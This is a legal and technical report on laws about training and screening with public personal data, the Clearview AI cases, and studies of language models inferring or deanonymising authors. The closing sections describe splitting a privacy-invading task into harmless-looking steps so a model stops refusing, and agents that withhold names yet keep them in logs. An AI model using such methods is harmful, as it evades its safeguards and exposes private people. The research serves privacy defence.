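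Sensitive information, such as a person's creed, medical history or criminal record, normally requires consent. The Act makes an exception for information published by certain parties, which include the person herself, public bodies, academic institutions and the press, but not ordinary strangers. If someone mentions a colleague's cancer on a forum, a company needs the colleague's consent to collect that post. AI developers found this rule difficult to apply because they can rarely tell who wrote a page. Legal 500's *Japan* lists legal uncertainty about collecting public sensitive data for training among the reasons for a reform.

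The Diet passed the reform on 10 July 2026. *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (Watanabe, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the new act, explains that a company may collect sensitive information without consent if the information is public when collected, the company uses it only for "statistical creation" or to supply others for that purpose, and the company announces beforehand who it is and what it is doing. It must keep the announcement up to date for as long as it handles the data.

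Statistical creation means analysing a large body of information to find its trends or properties, without producing information about an individual. The government accepts that this can include AI development. Watanabe's test is whether the output relates to a particular person, so pre-training a general model can qualify, but scoring job applicants one by one generally does not. He adds that the exception may also not cover putting personal data into a prompt, or retrieving it, to get an answer about one person, which is roughly what a screening agent does.

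Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission proposed the exception in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (2025). It argued that companies increasingly want to pool data, and that results with no link to a specific person carry little risk. That argument is persuasive for a table of disease rates but less so for a language model, which may memorise some of its training data.

Opposition parties in the upper house tried and failed to remove sensitive data from the exception. There was more controversy over a companion rule that lets organisations share data with each other without consent to create statistics. That rule is not limited to public data, and the government confirmed that it can cover unpublished medical histories with names attached. Japanese law now depends less on whether data was already public than on whether anyone can be singled out in the result.

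Companies that sell exempt data, or profit from using it for another purpose, will face Japan's first administrative fines for privacy violations. Each fine corresponds to what the company received for the violation, and the regulator can impose one only if more than 1,000 people are affected.

None of these exceptions or fines is in force yet. Tougher criminal penalties take effect on 17 January 2027, and the main reforms by mid-July 2028. The regulator plans to publish draft rules for comment in January or February, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026). The rules under discussion would put each exempt data-sharing deal on a single machine-readable web page that names both parties, according to *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026).

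### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has no specific exemption for public data, so its courts and regulator have had to work out how the general rules apply. In 2016 the Supreme Court allowed a legal information company to sell access to a law professor's career details it had taken from his university's website. The Court reasoned that someone who publishes information consents to uses that can be objectively inferred from what the information is and why it is public. That reasoning works for a professor's biography, but it would be hard to extend to billions of forum posts whose authors had no idea that anyone would train a model on them.

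South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, issued a guide for AI developers in July 2024. *South Korea unveils guidelines on AI developers' use* (Yoo, 2024) describes its aim as resolving legal uncertainty. Breezeinflow's *Government sets new standards for handling public data in AI development* says that the regulator looked at British and French work on legitimate interest, and at an American bill that excluded public information altogether. The regulator followed the European approach, and the guide names legitimate interest as a possible basis for training on public data, according to KLRI, a legislative research institute.

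The Korean version of legitimate interest is stricter on paper than the GDPR's. The company's interest must clearly outweigh the person's rights, whereas under the GDPR the person's rights must simply not outweigh the company's interest. So in a close case, a company should be able to rely on legitimate interest in the EU but not in South Korea. The practical effect depends on South Korea's regulator, which has been fairly welcoming to AI developers.

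In August 2025 the PIPC issued guidelines on generative AI that confirm the same legal basis. They are not binding, but in *South Korea Sets AI Standard* Baker McKenzie expects them to influence investigations of data breaches. The Commission has warned that indiscriminate scraping can infringe people's rights even when the data is public, according to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*. In July 2026 the PIPC added guidelines for AI in public bodies (PIPC, 2026).

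The 2024 guide mainly covers building and offering AI models. A separate part of the Act is more relevant to a company that uses an agent to make decisions. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), people can ask for an explanation of automated decisions and, in some cases, refuse them.

### Which conditions bind an agent

These five laws set different conditions based on the source of the data, the company's purpose in using it, the amount of data the company handles, and the effect on the person.

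| | Source | Purpose | Scale | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Open to the public, or observable by expected means | Appropriate to a reasonable person | None | Reasonable accuracy if a decision is likely |
| Canada | Five listed kinds | Appropriate; for three kinds, also tied to the reason for publication | None | Only as part of appropriateness |
| China | Disclosed by the person or lawfully by others | Part of "reasonable scope" | Part of "reasonable scope" | Consent if the effect is major |
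| Japan, now | Listed publishers, for sensitive data only | Specified by the company | None | No encouragement of unlawful or unjust acts |
| Japan, new exception | Any source public at the time | Statistics and AI development | A large body of data | No result about an individual |
| South Korea | No fixed list | A legitimate interest | No more than necessary | Company's interest must clearly outweigh her rights |

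Conditions on the source apply to an agent as it collects data, but they do not fit inferences well. In Canada, a company cannot find "Meera is ill" in any court record or directory, so the list of exempt sources does not cover that statement. The company might reply that it drew a conclusion and never collected the statement. Japan's regulator has given this reply some support. Under its guidelines, a record of buying religious books is not sensitive, because it only allows someone to infer a sensitive fact. It is less clear whether the conclusion itself is sensitive once a company writes it down, though the EU's Court of Justice would say that it is.

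**Purpose** conditions last longer because they apply to each new use of the data. How much they restrain a company depends on who chooses the purpose. A Japanese company chooses its own purpose and can simply announce that it screens tenants. For a Canadian court record, the relevant purpose is the court's, and the company cannot change it. The reasonable-person test in Singapore and Canada is vaguer, but it covers inferences, because many people would find it inappropriate for a letting company's agent to guess at illnesses.

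Limits on scale do little here, because a search about one applicant is always small compared with a web crawl. Japan's new exception has a minimum scale, because analysing one person can never be statistical creation. That makes sense if the danger lies in the output rather than the input. As a side effect, a small firm that misuses data about 900 people cannot receive one of the new fines.

Conditions on the **effect on the person** most directly bind an agent that makes decisions, because they apply regardless of the source or amount of the data. Under China's condition, which is the clearest example, a company can let its agent read a public post freely but may still need consent to use that post against its author. The company has to judge in advance whether the effect will be major, and it has an incentive to decide that it won't be, while the person finds out afterwards, if at all.

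### Meera in the five countries

**Singapore**'s law gives Meera little protection. The company needs no consent to use the clinic post, the court listing or the photo, and probably none for the neighbour's post if anyone could read it. Her best arguments are that guessing at her health is not an appropriate purpose and that the company made no reasonable effort to check its guesses. She may struggle to make either argument, because the company can claim its notes are evaluative opinions, which it does not have to show her.

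In **Canada**, for example in Toronto, the company could lawfully use almost nothing the agent found. Only the court listing comes from a source on the list, and courts do not publish listings for the purpose of scoring tenants. The company would need her consent to use the clinic post, the neighbour's post and the photo. She can ask to see the profile and complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who cannot fine the company. She can then go to the Federal Court for damages.

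A letting company in **China** may be allowed to run the search, but probably not to reject her based on the results. Losing a home probably counts as a major effect, in which case the company needed her consent to use the public items in its decision. She can also demand an explanation and insist that a person decide. Of the five countries, China gives her the best protection against the rejection itself, although the company could argue that losing one flat among many is not a major effect.

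The reform in **Japan** does not affect her case, because the new exception is for statistics and a score about one tenant is not a statistic. The company can already collect all four items if it has published a purpose that covers screening. She wrote the clinic post herself, so the consent rule for sensitive data does not apply to it. She can ask to see the profile and have factual errors corrected, but she has no general right to refuse an automated decision.

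In **South Korea**, the company would have to show that its interest in searching the web for her clearly outweighs her rights, which is hard to do, as it was in France. Its use of the inferred illness is even harder to justify, since health data normally requires separate consent. Meera can ask where the company got its information and why the agent rejected her, but she may not be able to refuse the automated decision if the company can present it as a step towards the contract she applied for.

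## Clearview AI: one face database judged under many laws

Meera's case is invented, but regulators and courts have spent more than six years on a real one involving photos like hers. Clearview AI, an American company, copies pictures of people from open websites and sells government agencies the ability to search them by face. It handles a picture from Lyon much as it handles one from Toronto or Chicago, so the laws and the means of enforcing them explain most of the differences in outcome.

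### How a photo becomes searchable

Clearview's software crawls public websites, including social media, and copies images that contain faces. It then converts each face into a set of numbers reflecting the geometry of its features, which the Seventh Circuit's federal appeals ruling *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) calls a "facial vector". Developers train such software so that two photos of one person produce similar numbers, even if she has aged or changed her glasses, while photos of different people produce different ones. When an officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software computes its vector, finds the closest vectors in the database and returns the matching photos with links to the pages they came from.

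The officer doesn't need a name to search. A woman in the background of a stranger's photo of a demonstration may match the portrait on her employer's website, where the caption names her. Depending on the pages it finds, a search can also reveal her relationships or religion.

An employer may post a woman's portrait on its staff list, and a stranger may post a photo of a crowd that includes her. Neither publishes a face vector, the set of numbers that lets software recognise her in other photos. Vectors are meant for comparison, and comparing the vectors from these two photos shows that the woman in the crowd is the woman on the staff list, which neither page states. Clearview could argue that a vector adds nothing to a photo because anyone with similar software could compute it, but that is true only of a single photo on its own.

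Like any inference, a match can be wrong. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that Clearview's database holds more than 60 billion images, taken from social media, news sites, the payment app Venmo and other open sources. If the software confused two strangers once in 100 million comparisons, one search of 60 billion images would return about 600 false matches. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but also miss some true matches.

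Clearview's early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's. Since at least 2022, it has served only federal and state agencies and their contractors. Immigration and Customs Enforcement is a paying customer (Cushing and Masnick, *Clearview stories*). The Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the service months before it announced that it wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations, according to Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026).

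Clearview is also testing a tool that, after matching a face, looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. The prototype needs only a face to start compiling a file, whereas IcebergExplorer, the agent that Chen and colleagues built, needed a name and an affiliation.

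### The main decisions

| Place | Decision | Sum | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Joint finding, February 2021; orders in three provinces, December 2021 | None | Appeal court upheld British Columbia's order, February 2026; Alberta appeal listed for October 2026 |
| Australia | Order to stop and delete, October 2021 | None | Regulator gave up enforcement, August 2024 |
| Italy | Fine, February 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
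| United Kingdom | Fine and order, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Court of Appeal hearing, October 2026 |
| Greece | Fine, July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | Fine, October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | No known payment |
| Netherlands | Fine, September 2024 | €30.5 million | No known payment |
| Illinois | Settlement with the ACLU, May 2022; class settlement, March 2025 | Stake worth about $52 million | Appeals court threw out the class settlement, July 2026 |

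### Fines in Europe, an order in Australia

Under the GDPR, an ordinary portrait is not special category data, but it becomes so when someone processes it by technical means to identify the person uniquely, as Clearview does when it computes a vector for face search. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public does not cover these vectors, because people published at most their portraits. The French regulator also rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis, reasoning that people who put photos online do not expect them to be used in a police recognition system.

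The four EU fines come to €90.5 million. France added its €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the order to stop. The company maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It seems to have paid nothing. Regulators have little to seize in Europe, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' penalties. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article on the Czech site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová calls the case a test of how Europe enforces GDPR rights and judges that the test is going badly.

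Europeans have looked for other ways to apply pressure. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face consequences if they travel to Europe. The decisions against Clearview have had one practical effect, making its product unsellable in Europe. Sweden's regulator had already fined the country's police in 2021 for using it. But this does little for Europeans whose faces are in the database, because American agencies can still search for them.

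Australia got a similar result without a fine. Its privacy law treats biometric templates as sensitive information, which companies normally need consent to collect. In October 2021 the regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and to destroy those it had. A tribunal agreed in May 2023 that the company had collected sensitive information without consent, and that it did business in Australia despite having no office there. In August 2024 the regulator decided that further action was not worth the resources, though the order formally remains in force.

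### The British case and the foreign police

Clearview challenged the British fine, and so far the dispute has been only about whether the regulator had the power to impose it. The GDPR and its British version cover a company abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU or the UK, respectively. In October 2023 a first tribunal held that Clearview met this condition but was exempt because it worked exclusively for foreign governments, as Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* explains.

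The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*. The judges interpreted "monitoring" broadly enough that collecting and sorting data by machine for possible later use can qualify, even if nobody is watching. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, they also held that one organisation can do the monitoring and another the related processing, so Clearview's scraping counts if its clients do the monitoring. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, so no British court has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law.

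The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days from 19 October 2026 and has apparently not ruled yet. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues: whether Clearview itself monitors anyone, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. Privacy International, a campaign group intervening against Clearview, argues that the company loses if it monitors people itself, because it does not claim any state's immunity for its own activities. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and warns that a deletion order could end its business.

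The argument about foreign clients has some force. No British regulator could fine an American police force that built this database itself, and a rule that binds the supplier restrains the police indirectly. But Clearview copies the faces before any officer has asked about anyone, and keeps them even if none ever does, so it is hard to treat the collection as the act of a foreign state. If the court accepted the argument, any surveillance company could avoid British privacy law by selling only to foreign governments.

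### Canada: the list falls, the order stands

Canada's federal privacy regulator and its counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec began a joint investigation in February 2020, after Clearview started marketing its service to Canadian clients. Clearview left the Canadian market before the investigation ended. The regulators found that it had collected people's images without consent and for no reasonable or appropriate purpose. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, Clearview argued that the photos were publicly available and so exempt from the consent rules. In December 2021, the three provincial regulators ordered it to stop collecting images and delete those it held.

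Clearview called the British Columbia order "impossible" to carry out, according to *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply* (2025), a note by the law firm Torys. The order is difficult to carry out because a photo rarely shows where the person in it lives, and finding every British Columbian in the database would itself mean identifying millions of people. But Clearview created this problem by collecting everything, which left it unable to tell lawful data from unlawful data. It does offer an opt-out to residents of Illinois and some other American states, but this helps only people who have heard of Clearview, and they normally have to send in a photo so that the company can find them.

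The Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the order on 18 February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The judges held that the province's law applied to the company and that the scraped photos were not publicly available as the law defines it. In April, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal.

In May 2025, a judge ruled on Alberta's order against Clearview. Alberta's law, like the federal one, waives consent only for listed sources, including publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. The province's Commissioner had taken this to exclude social media. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the judge found this reading reasonable because magazines have editors and people buy them. But he held that the law, read this way, violated the freedom of expression guaranteed by Canada's Charter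 of Rights.

The judge's reasoning concerned search engines more than face recognition. According to the law firm Dentons, scraping by a bot can count as protected expression when it is part of a process that ends in conveying meaning. Search engines convey meaning to their users, yet the law required them to have the consent of everyone on the pages they copied. The judge found no good justification for such a broad rule. *Privacy, internet scraping and Canadian privacy law* (Sookman, 2025), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, concludes that search engines can now use what people make public about themselves without restrictions.

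That goes a little too far for anyone except an ordinary search engine. Blakes' *Alberta court expands scope of the publicly available exception to consent requirement* explains that the exception now covers what people publish about themselves online without privacy settings, but only if it is used for a reasonable purpose. Clearview won its constitutional argument, but the judge upheld the Commissioner's order because the company did not meet the reasonable purpose requirement. The Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the regulator's record of the litigation, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026.

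The two provinces disagree less than the headlines imply. Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025) notes that Clearview raised three issues in Alberta, namely whether the provincial law covered it, what "publicly available" means, and free expression. The first court to hear the case in British Columbia had considered only the first two. A letting company in Calgary would no longer need Meera's consent to read her clinic post or copy her photo, though one in Toronto would. The Calgary company would still have to show that screening tenants this way is reasonable. The neighbour's post would stay protected because Meera did not publish it.

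### Illinois: a share in the company

The law that has cost Clearview the most money is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which has no exception for public data. A private company may not collect a scan of someone's face geometry until it has told them in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and has their written release. Photographs are not biometric identifiers under the Act, but judges have held that a scan made from a photograph can be. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

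The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was the first plaintiff to settle. Its May 2022 agreement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to the database except in compliance with the Act, and also created the Illinois opt-out. Because the Act does not bind state agencies, the settlement left Clearview's government business largely intact.

A separate class action covers everyone in the United States whose biometric data is or was in the database. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the court applied the 2024 BIPA amendment to pending cases, so repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation. Even so, a million Illinois residents at $1,000 each could claim $1 billion, while Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024. The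 mediator, a retired judge, said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

The lawyers therefore settled for a payout worth 23% of Clearview if it goes public, merges or sells itself, or, as a fallback, 17% of its revenue over a limited period. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the settlement, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. All eight original class representatives refused the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. A district judge approved it in March 2025. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that 23 state attorneys general had opposed it.

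Two class members appealed, arguing that the deal let the scraping continue and tied people's compensation to the growth of the business they were suing. The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on 13 July 2026 on the narrower ground that nobody had negotiated for the people who would get only one share. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with paying victims in equity. They called the nationwide claim speculative, partly because Clearview had only scraped and analysed photos that were already public. They also noted that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate.

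In US states without a biometric law, a photo's public availability still counts heavily against a claim. A California jury may test this soon. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* gives a trial date of 1 March 2027 for a 2021 suit that relies partly on the privacy right in the state's constitution.

### Clearview's defence

Clearview has a better case than its record suggests. A detective may spend a week comparing a suspect's picture with open profiles, and hardly anyone would call that unlawful. Clearview makes the same comparison in seconds, using images it obtained without a password or deception, and directs the officer to pages anyone can open. Its database has helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people, as the district judge in the class action acknowledged. A rule requiring consent from everyone in every photo prohibits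 the search, because no improvement to the search could satisfy it.

Clearview adds that analysing lawfully obtained facts is speech, an argument that draws on *Sorrell*, the 2011 ruling on prescription records. It also objects to being regulated by countries where it has no office, staff or customers. If having residents in the data is enough to give a country jurisdiction, a small website with an international readership could face dozens of privacy laws at once.

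Most judges in Canada, Australia and Britain have rejected the argument that local law doesn't apply to Clearview because it is based abroad, since the people whose faces it collects are in the country. The results of free speech challenges have depended on how broadly the law is written. An Illinois state judge in 2021 and a federal judge there in 2022 accepted that the state's biometric privacy law affects speech. They upheld its use against Clearview because it mainly regulates making a faceprint and still lets anyone look at, copy or publish the photo. Alberta's consent rule failed because it restricted Google's handling of a news page as well as Clearview's handling of a face. This gives legislators a reason to regulate faceprints directly instead of trying to define which photos are public.

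### The AI Act's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping is untargeted if it collects whatever faces it finds, without looking for particular people. The ban applies regardless of who posted the photo or what the website allows, with no balancing test. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

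The ban is strict but narrow. It does not cover scraping faces to train an image generator, because the result is not a recognition database. It also does not cover an agent that looks for pictures of one named person. As worded, it applies to systems that build or extend a database, so other rules must govern searches of an existing one.

The AI Act's ban also does little about Clearview's current business. The Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce output that someone uses there. Clearview sells to American agencies, which mostly use the results in the United States. The ban keeps Clearview from returning to the European market but does not require it to delete European faces from its database. The GDPR's monitoring rule does cover the database, because it depends on where the person being monitored is, and the uncollected fines are based on that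 rule.

### The same database in India

Suppose a company in Bengaluru built a database like Clearview's from Indian faces. The exclusion for public data in section 3(c)(ii) of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act would let it copy any portrait that the person shown had chosen to post publicly. Pictures that other people posted, such as those in wedding albums or on staff pages, would remain protected. A crawler cannot reliably tell the two apart, so the company would be breaking the Act with an unknown share of its images.

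The exclusion may or may not cover the vectors, as with the illness that the agent inferred from Meera's clinic post. If it covers inferences, the company can use the vector of a selfie as freely as the selfie itself. Otherwise the company needs consent for each vector and has no realistic way to ask for it. Requiring consent is easier to defend here than for the illness, because nobody could describe a set of numbers as a restatement of her post. But the Act, unlike the laws of Illinois and California, has no rule on biometric data that would settle the question.

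The company might not need the exclusion, because Section 17(1) lifts most duties for preventing an offence as well as for investigating one, and its wording is not limited to the police. A company that sold searches only to police forces would argue that its whole database serves those purposes. A court could answer that copying everybody's face in case one of them commits a crime is not investigation, but it would be harder to say that it is not prevention.

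From the United States, Clearview itself could scrape the faces of people in India without breaching the Act, even from photos that someone else posted. The Act covers processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, and Clearview offers them none. The 2019 bill would also have covered foreign companies that profile people in India, much like the GDPR's monitoring rule, but the 2023 Act left that out.

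## Experiments on what language models infer from public posts

Clearview needs a face to connect two web pages, but a language model can often connect them through what people write. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well models do this. Some experiments test whether a model can infer facts about an author, such as age or home city, and others test whether it can identify the author by name. There are only a few such studies, because 92% of the AI privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li sorted deal with memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats.

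### Guessing facts about an author

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments and guessed eight attributes of the users: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models and counted how often each model's guesses matched their own.

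GPT-4, the strongest of the nine models, matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), reached 86% on current location and did worst on income (63%). The researchers estimate that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human readers did. Much of the models' ability depends on knowledge of small facts. In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers commonly turn this way.

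No Reddit user confirmed any of the labels, so the 85.5% measures agreement with the researchers. If a model and a human reader share a mistaken assumption, for example that anyone who mentions a husband is a woman, the model's wrong answer counts as correct. The researchers took comments only from 381 forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and scored only the labels they felt fairly sure of. The test therefore provides little evidence about people who reveal less.

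Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but some inferences remain doubtful because of what they try to infer. A person's city has a right answer that somebody could check, whereas "likely to pay her rent late" is a prediction about character and circumstances. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) object to the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", and they use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex concept to fit data that barely represents it. The agent's prediction about Meera fits their description well because it rests on a court listing with two names and a date. A model's success at guessing cities doesn't support that prediction.

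### Naming the author

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model can identify people by name from their posts on Hacker News, a technology forum where many people write under usernames. They chose 338 users whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the answers. They summarised each user's posts, deleted names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

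In this result, recall (the share of all targets that the system named correctly) was 67%, and precision (the share of the names it gave that were right) was 90%. The operator can raise precision by keeping only the system's most confident answers, but recall then falls.

The researchers also built a system that works in the opposite direction, from a named person to her pseudonymous account. It has four stages:

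1. a model summarises what each account reveals about its owner;
2. software compares the summaries and draws up a shortlist;
3. a stronger model picks one account from the shortlist or none;
4. a confidence score decides which matches to keep.

Researchers tested a method for matching people's LinkedIn profiles to their Hacker News accounts, using 987 profiles and about 89,000 accounts. At 99% precision, it found the right account for 45% of the people. Without its third stage, it found 4%. A method adapted from a 2008 attack that identified Netflix customers from their film ratings found 0.1%.

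The older method needed specialist work for each new kind of data, and language models reduce that work too. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix data and gave GPT-5 general instructions instead of a purpose-built program. Given only two slightly inaccurate ratings, GPT-5 picked the right customer out of 1,000 in 79% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 did so in 53% of cases, so the advantage depended on the model.

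People who post more are easier to link across accounts. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both a general film forum and a more specialised one, and treated each person's posts in the two forums as separate accounts. At 90% precision, the system linked 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both forums, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Changing accounts may not help much either. In another test, the researchers split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and placed the later parts among 10,000 candidates. The full system still linked about a third of the users at 99% precision. It would probably do worse on people who wanted to keep two accounts separate, since they would try to write differently in the second, and these users had no reason to.

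### The same accuracy with more candidates

As with Clearview's face searches, a larger pool of candidates produces more false matches. Suppose a program compares 100 anonymous accounts with a list of named people that includes all the accounts' owners. It recognises the right person 90% of the time and wrongly matches an account to someone else once in 10,000 comparisons.

| | List of 1,000 employees | List of 1,000,000 residents |
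|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with strangers | About 100,000 | About 100 million |
| Right names | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong names | 10 | 10,000 |
| Share of names that are right | 90% | Under 1% |

The program is equally accurate in both columns. To bring the number of wrong names in the city back down to ten, it would have to wrongly match a stranger only once in 10 million comparisons.

Lermen and colleagues' system gives at most one name per search, so it could not produce 10,000 wrong names from 100 accounts. A larger pool lowers its recall instead. At 90% precision, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates, 63% among 10,000 and 55% among 89,000. If that trend continues, it would find 45% among a million and 27% among 100 million, but the researchers did not test pools that large.

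These figures also assume that there is somebody to find. Many people have no second account, and a system that always looks for one will sometimes attach a stranger's account to them. Lermen and colleagues express this in a formula:

precision = (m × R) ÷ (m × R + m × W + (1 − m) × F)

Here m is the share of searches that have a true match, and R is recall. W is how often the system picks the wrong candidate when a true match exists, and F is how often it picks a candidate when there is no true match. As m shrinks, the result depends mostly on F.

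The researchers estimate that a simpler version of their attack would keep 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, though they call this conclusion a conjecture. A million searches would then include 100 true matches, of which the system would find nine. To keep 90% precision, it could give only one wrong name in those million searches. But the researchers measured the error rate on 5,000 searches without a match, far too few to tell a rate of one in a million from one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, the nine right names would come with about 100 wrong ones. A company that checked every applicant for hidden accounts could easily face this problem, because most applicants would have none.

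### Agents that search the web

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI tool had conducted with professionals about their work, with identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that widely available agents could link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists' interviews and judged nine of its matches right and two wrong. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is much lower than in the smaller samples because those consisted of scientists who had described particular research projects, which lead to papers with named authors. Few other workers leave such a public record. None of these researchers had a list of true names to check against.

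To know each interviewee's identity for certain, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews from web pages about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. They told agents in 15 configurations to name the interviewee. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases, with average times ranging from 41 seconds to just over four minutes.

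Web search improved every model tested both with and without it. But three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, named 15% to 28% of the people without search. They had evidently learned about these people in training, so deleting a web page would not have hidden those people completely. But when Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 without web access about their 30 computer scientists, who had a smaller public presence, it offered about three facts per person, none correct.

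Many agents could tell a good match from a guess. Six of Wen and Li's configurations were right in only 18% to 45% of all the names they offered, but in 89% to 97% of those they marked as high confidence. A company can't use these ratings to filter out guesses if it makes its agent return an answer for every applicant. Errors can also hurt people who are mistaken for the applicant. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

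Someone could use an agent like Lermen and colleagues' to produce names, then run IcebergExplorer, Chen and colleagues' profiling agent, on those names for less than $10 a person in total. At 90% precision, one profile in ten would describe the wrong person, even though nearly every fact in it could be true of that person.

An agent may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. They then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When the researchers explicitly asked who appeared in both tables, the rates rose to 92% and 85%. Real datasets are larger and may contain no match, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary work. They do suggest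 that a company could end up linking a person to an anonymous record without trying to.

### Defences

The usual defence is to delete names and other obvious identifiers. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial tool that removed every place name it could detect, and GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The remaining clues were in dialect and context, which the tool did not remove.

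Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one configuration had solved. The table gives the average share of interviewees that 12 configurations still named.

| Defence | Named correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62% |
| Mask names and paraphrase the text | 46% |
| Delete passages that a specially trained model flags | 35% |
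| Replace personal details with false ones | 34% |
| Instruct the agent not to identify anyone | 22% |

Masking does little because an ordinary phrase, such as one that combines a job, a project and a period of years, can identify someone. After masking, at least one configuration still named the interviewee in 85% of the interviews.

False details work better, but some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. An interview full of false details is also of little use to researchers. The specially trained model seems more promising. Wen and Li taught a small model to spot risky passages by showing it what earlier attackers had searched for. Deleting those passages removed under 3% of the text. A university could use this method before publishing interviews, but it is less help to people whose posts are already online.

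The instruction had the lowest average, but results varied widely by model. Two configurations stopped naming people altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick gave a name for 139 of the 143 interviews. Even when agents withheld the name, they had come across it in their searches 37% of the time and still described the person in detail 58% of the time. A company that relied on such an instruction might therefore have the name in its logs while its reports looked anonymous.

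Ko and colleagues also found that a privacy instruction could reduce identification to almost nothing. The instruction only slightly reduced GPT-5's success at the legitimate task, but Claude 4.5 became so cautious that its success fell from 99% to 45% when the user had named a target.

These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that models told to refuse privacy-invading tasks complied anyway. The difference is probably due to how much of the task the models could see. Wen and Li explicitly told their agents to identify someone, so the conflict with the instruction was obvious. Chen and colleagues split the job into steps that each look harmless, such as scoring a search result or extracting text from a page. Google's own deep research tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all of their requests, but the same model refused only 3% of them inside IcebergExplorer.

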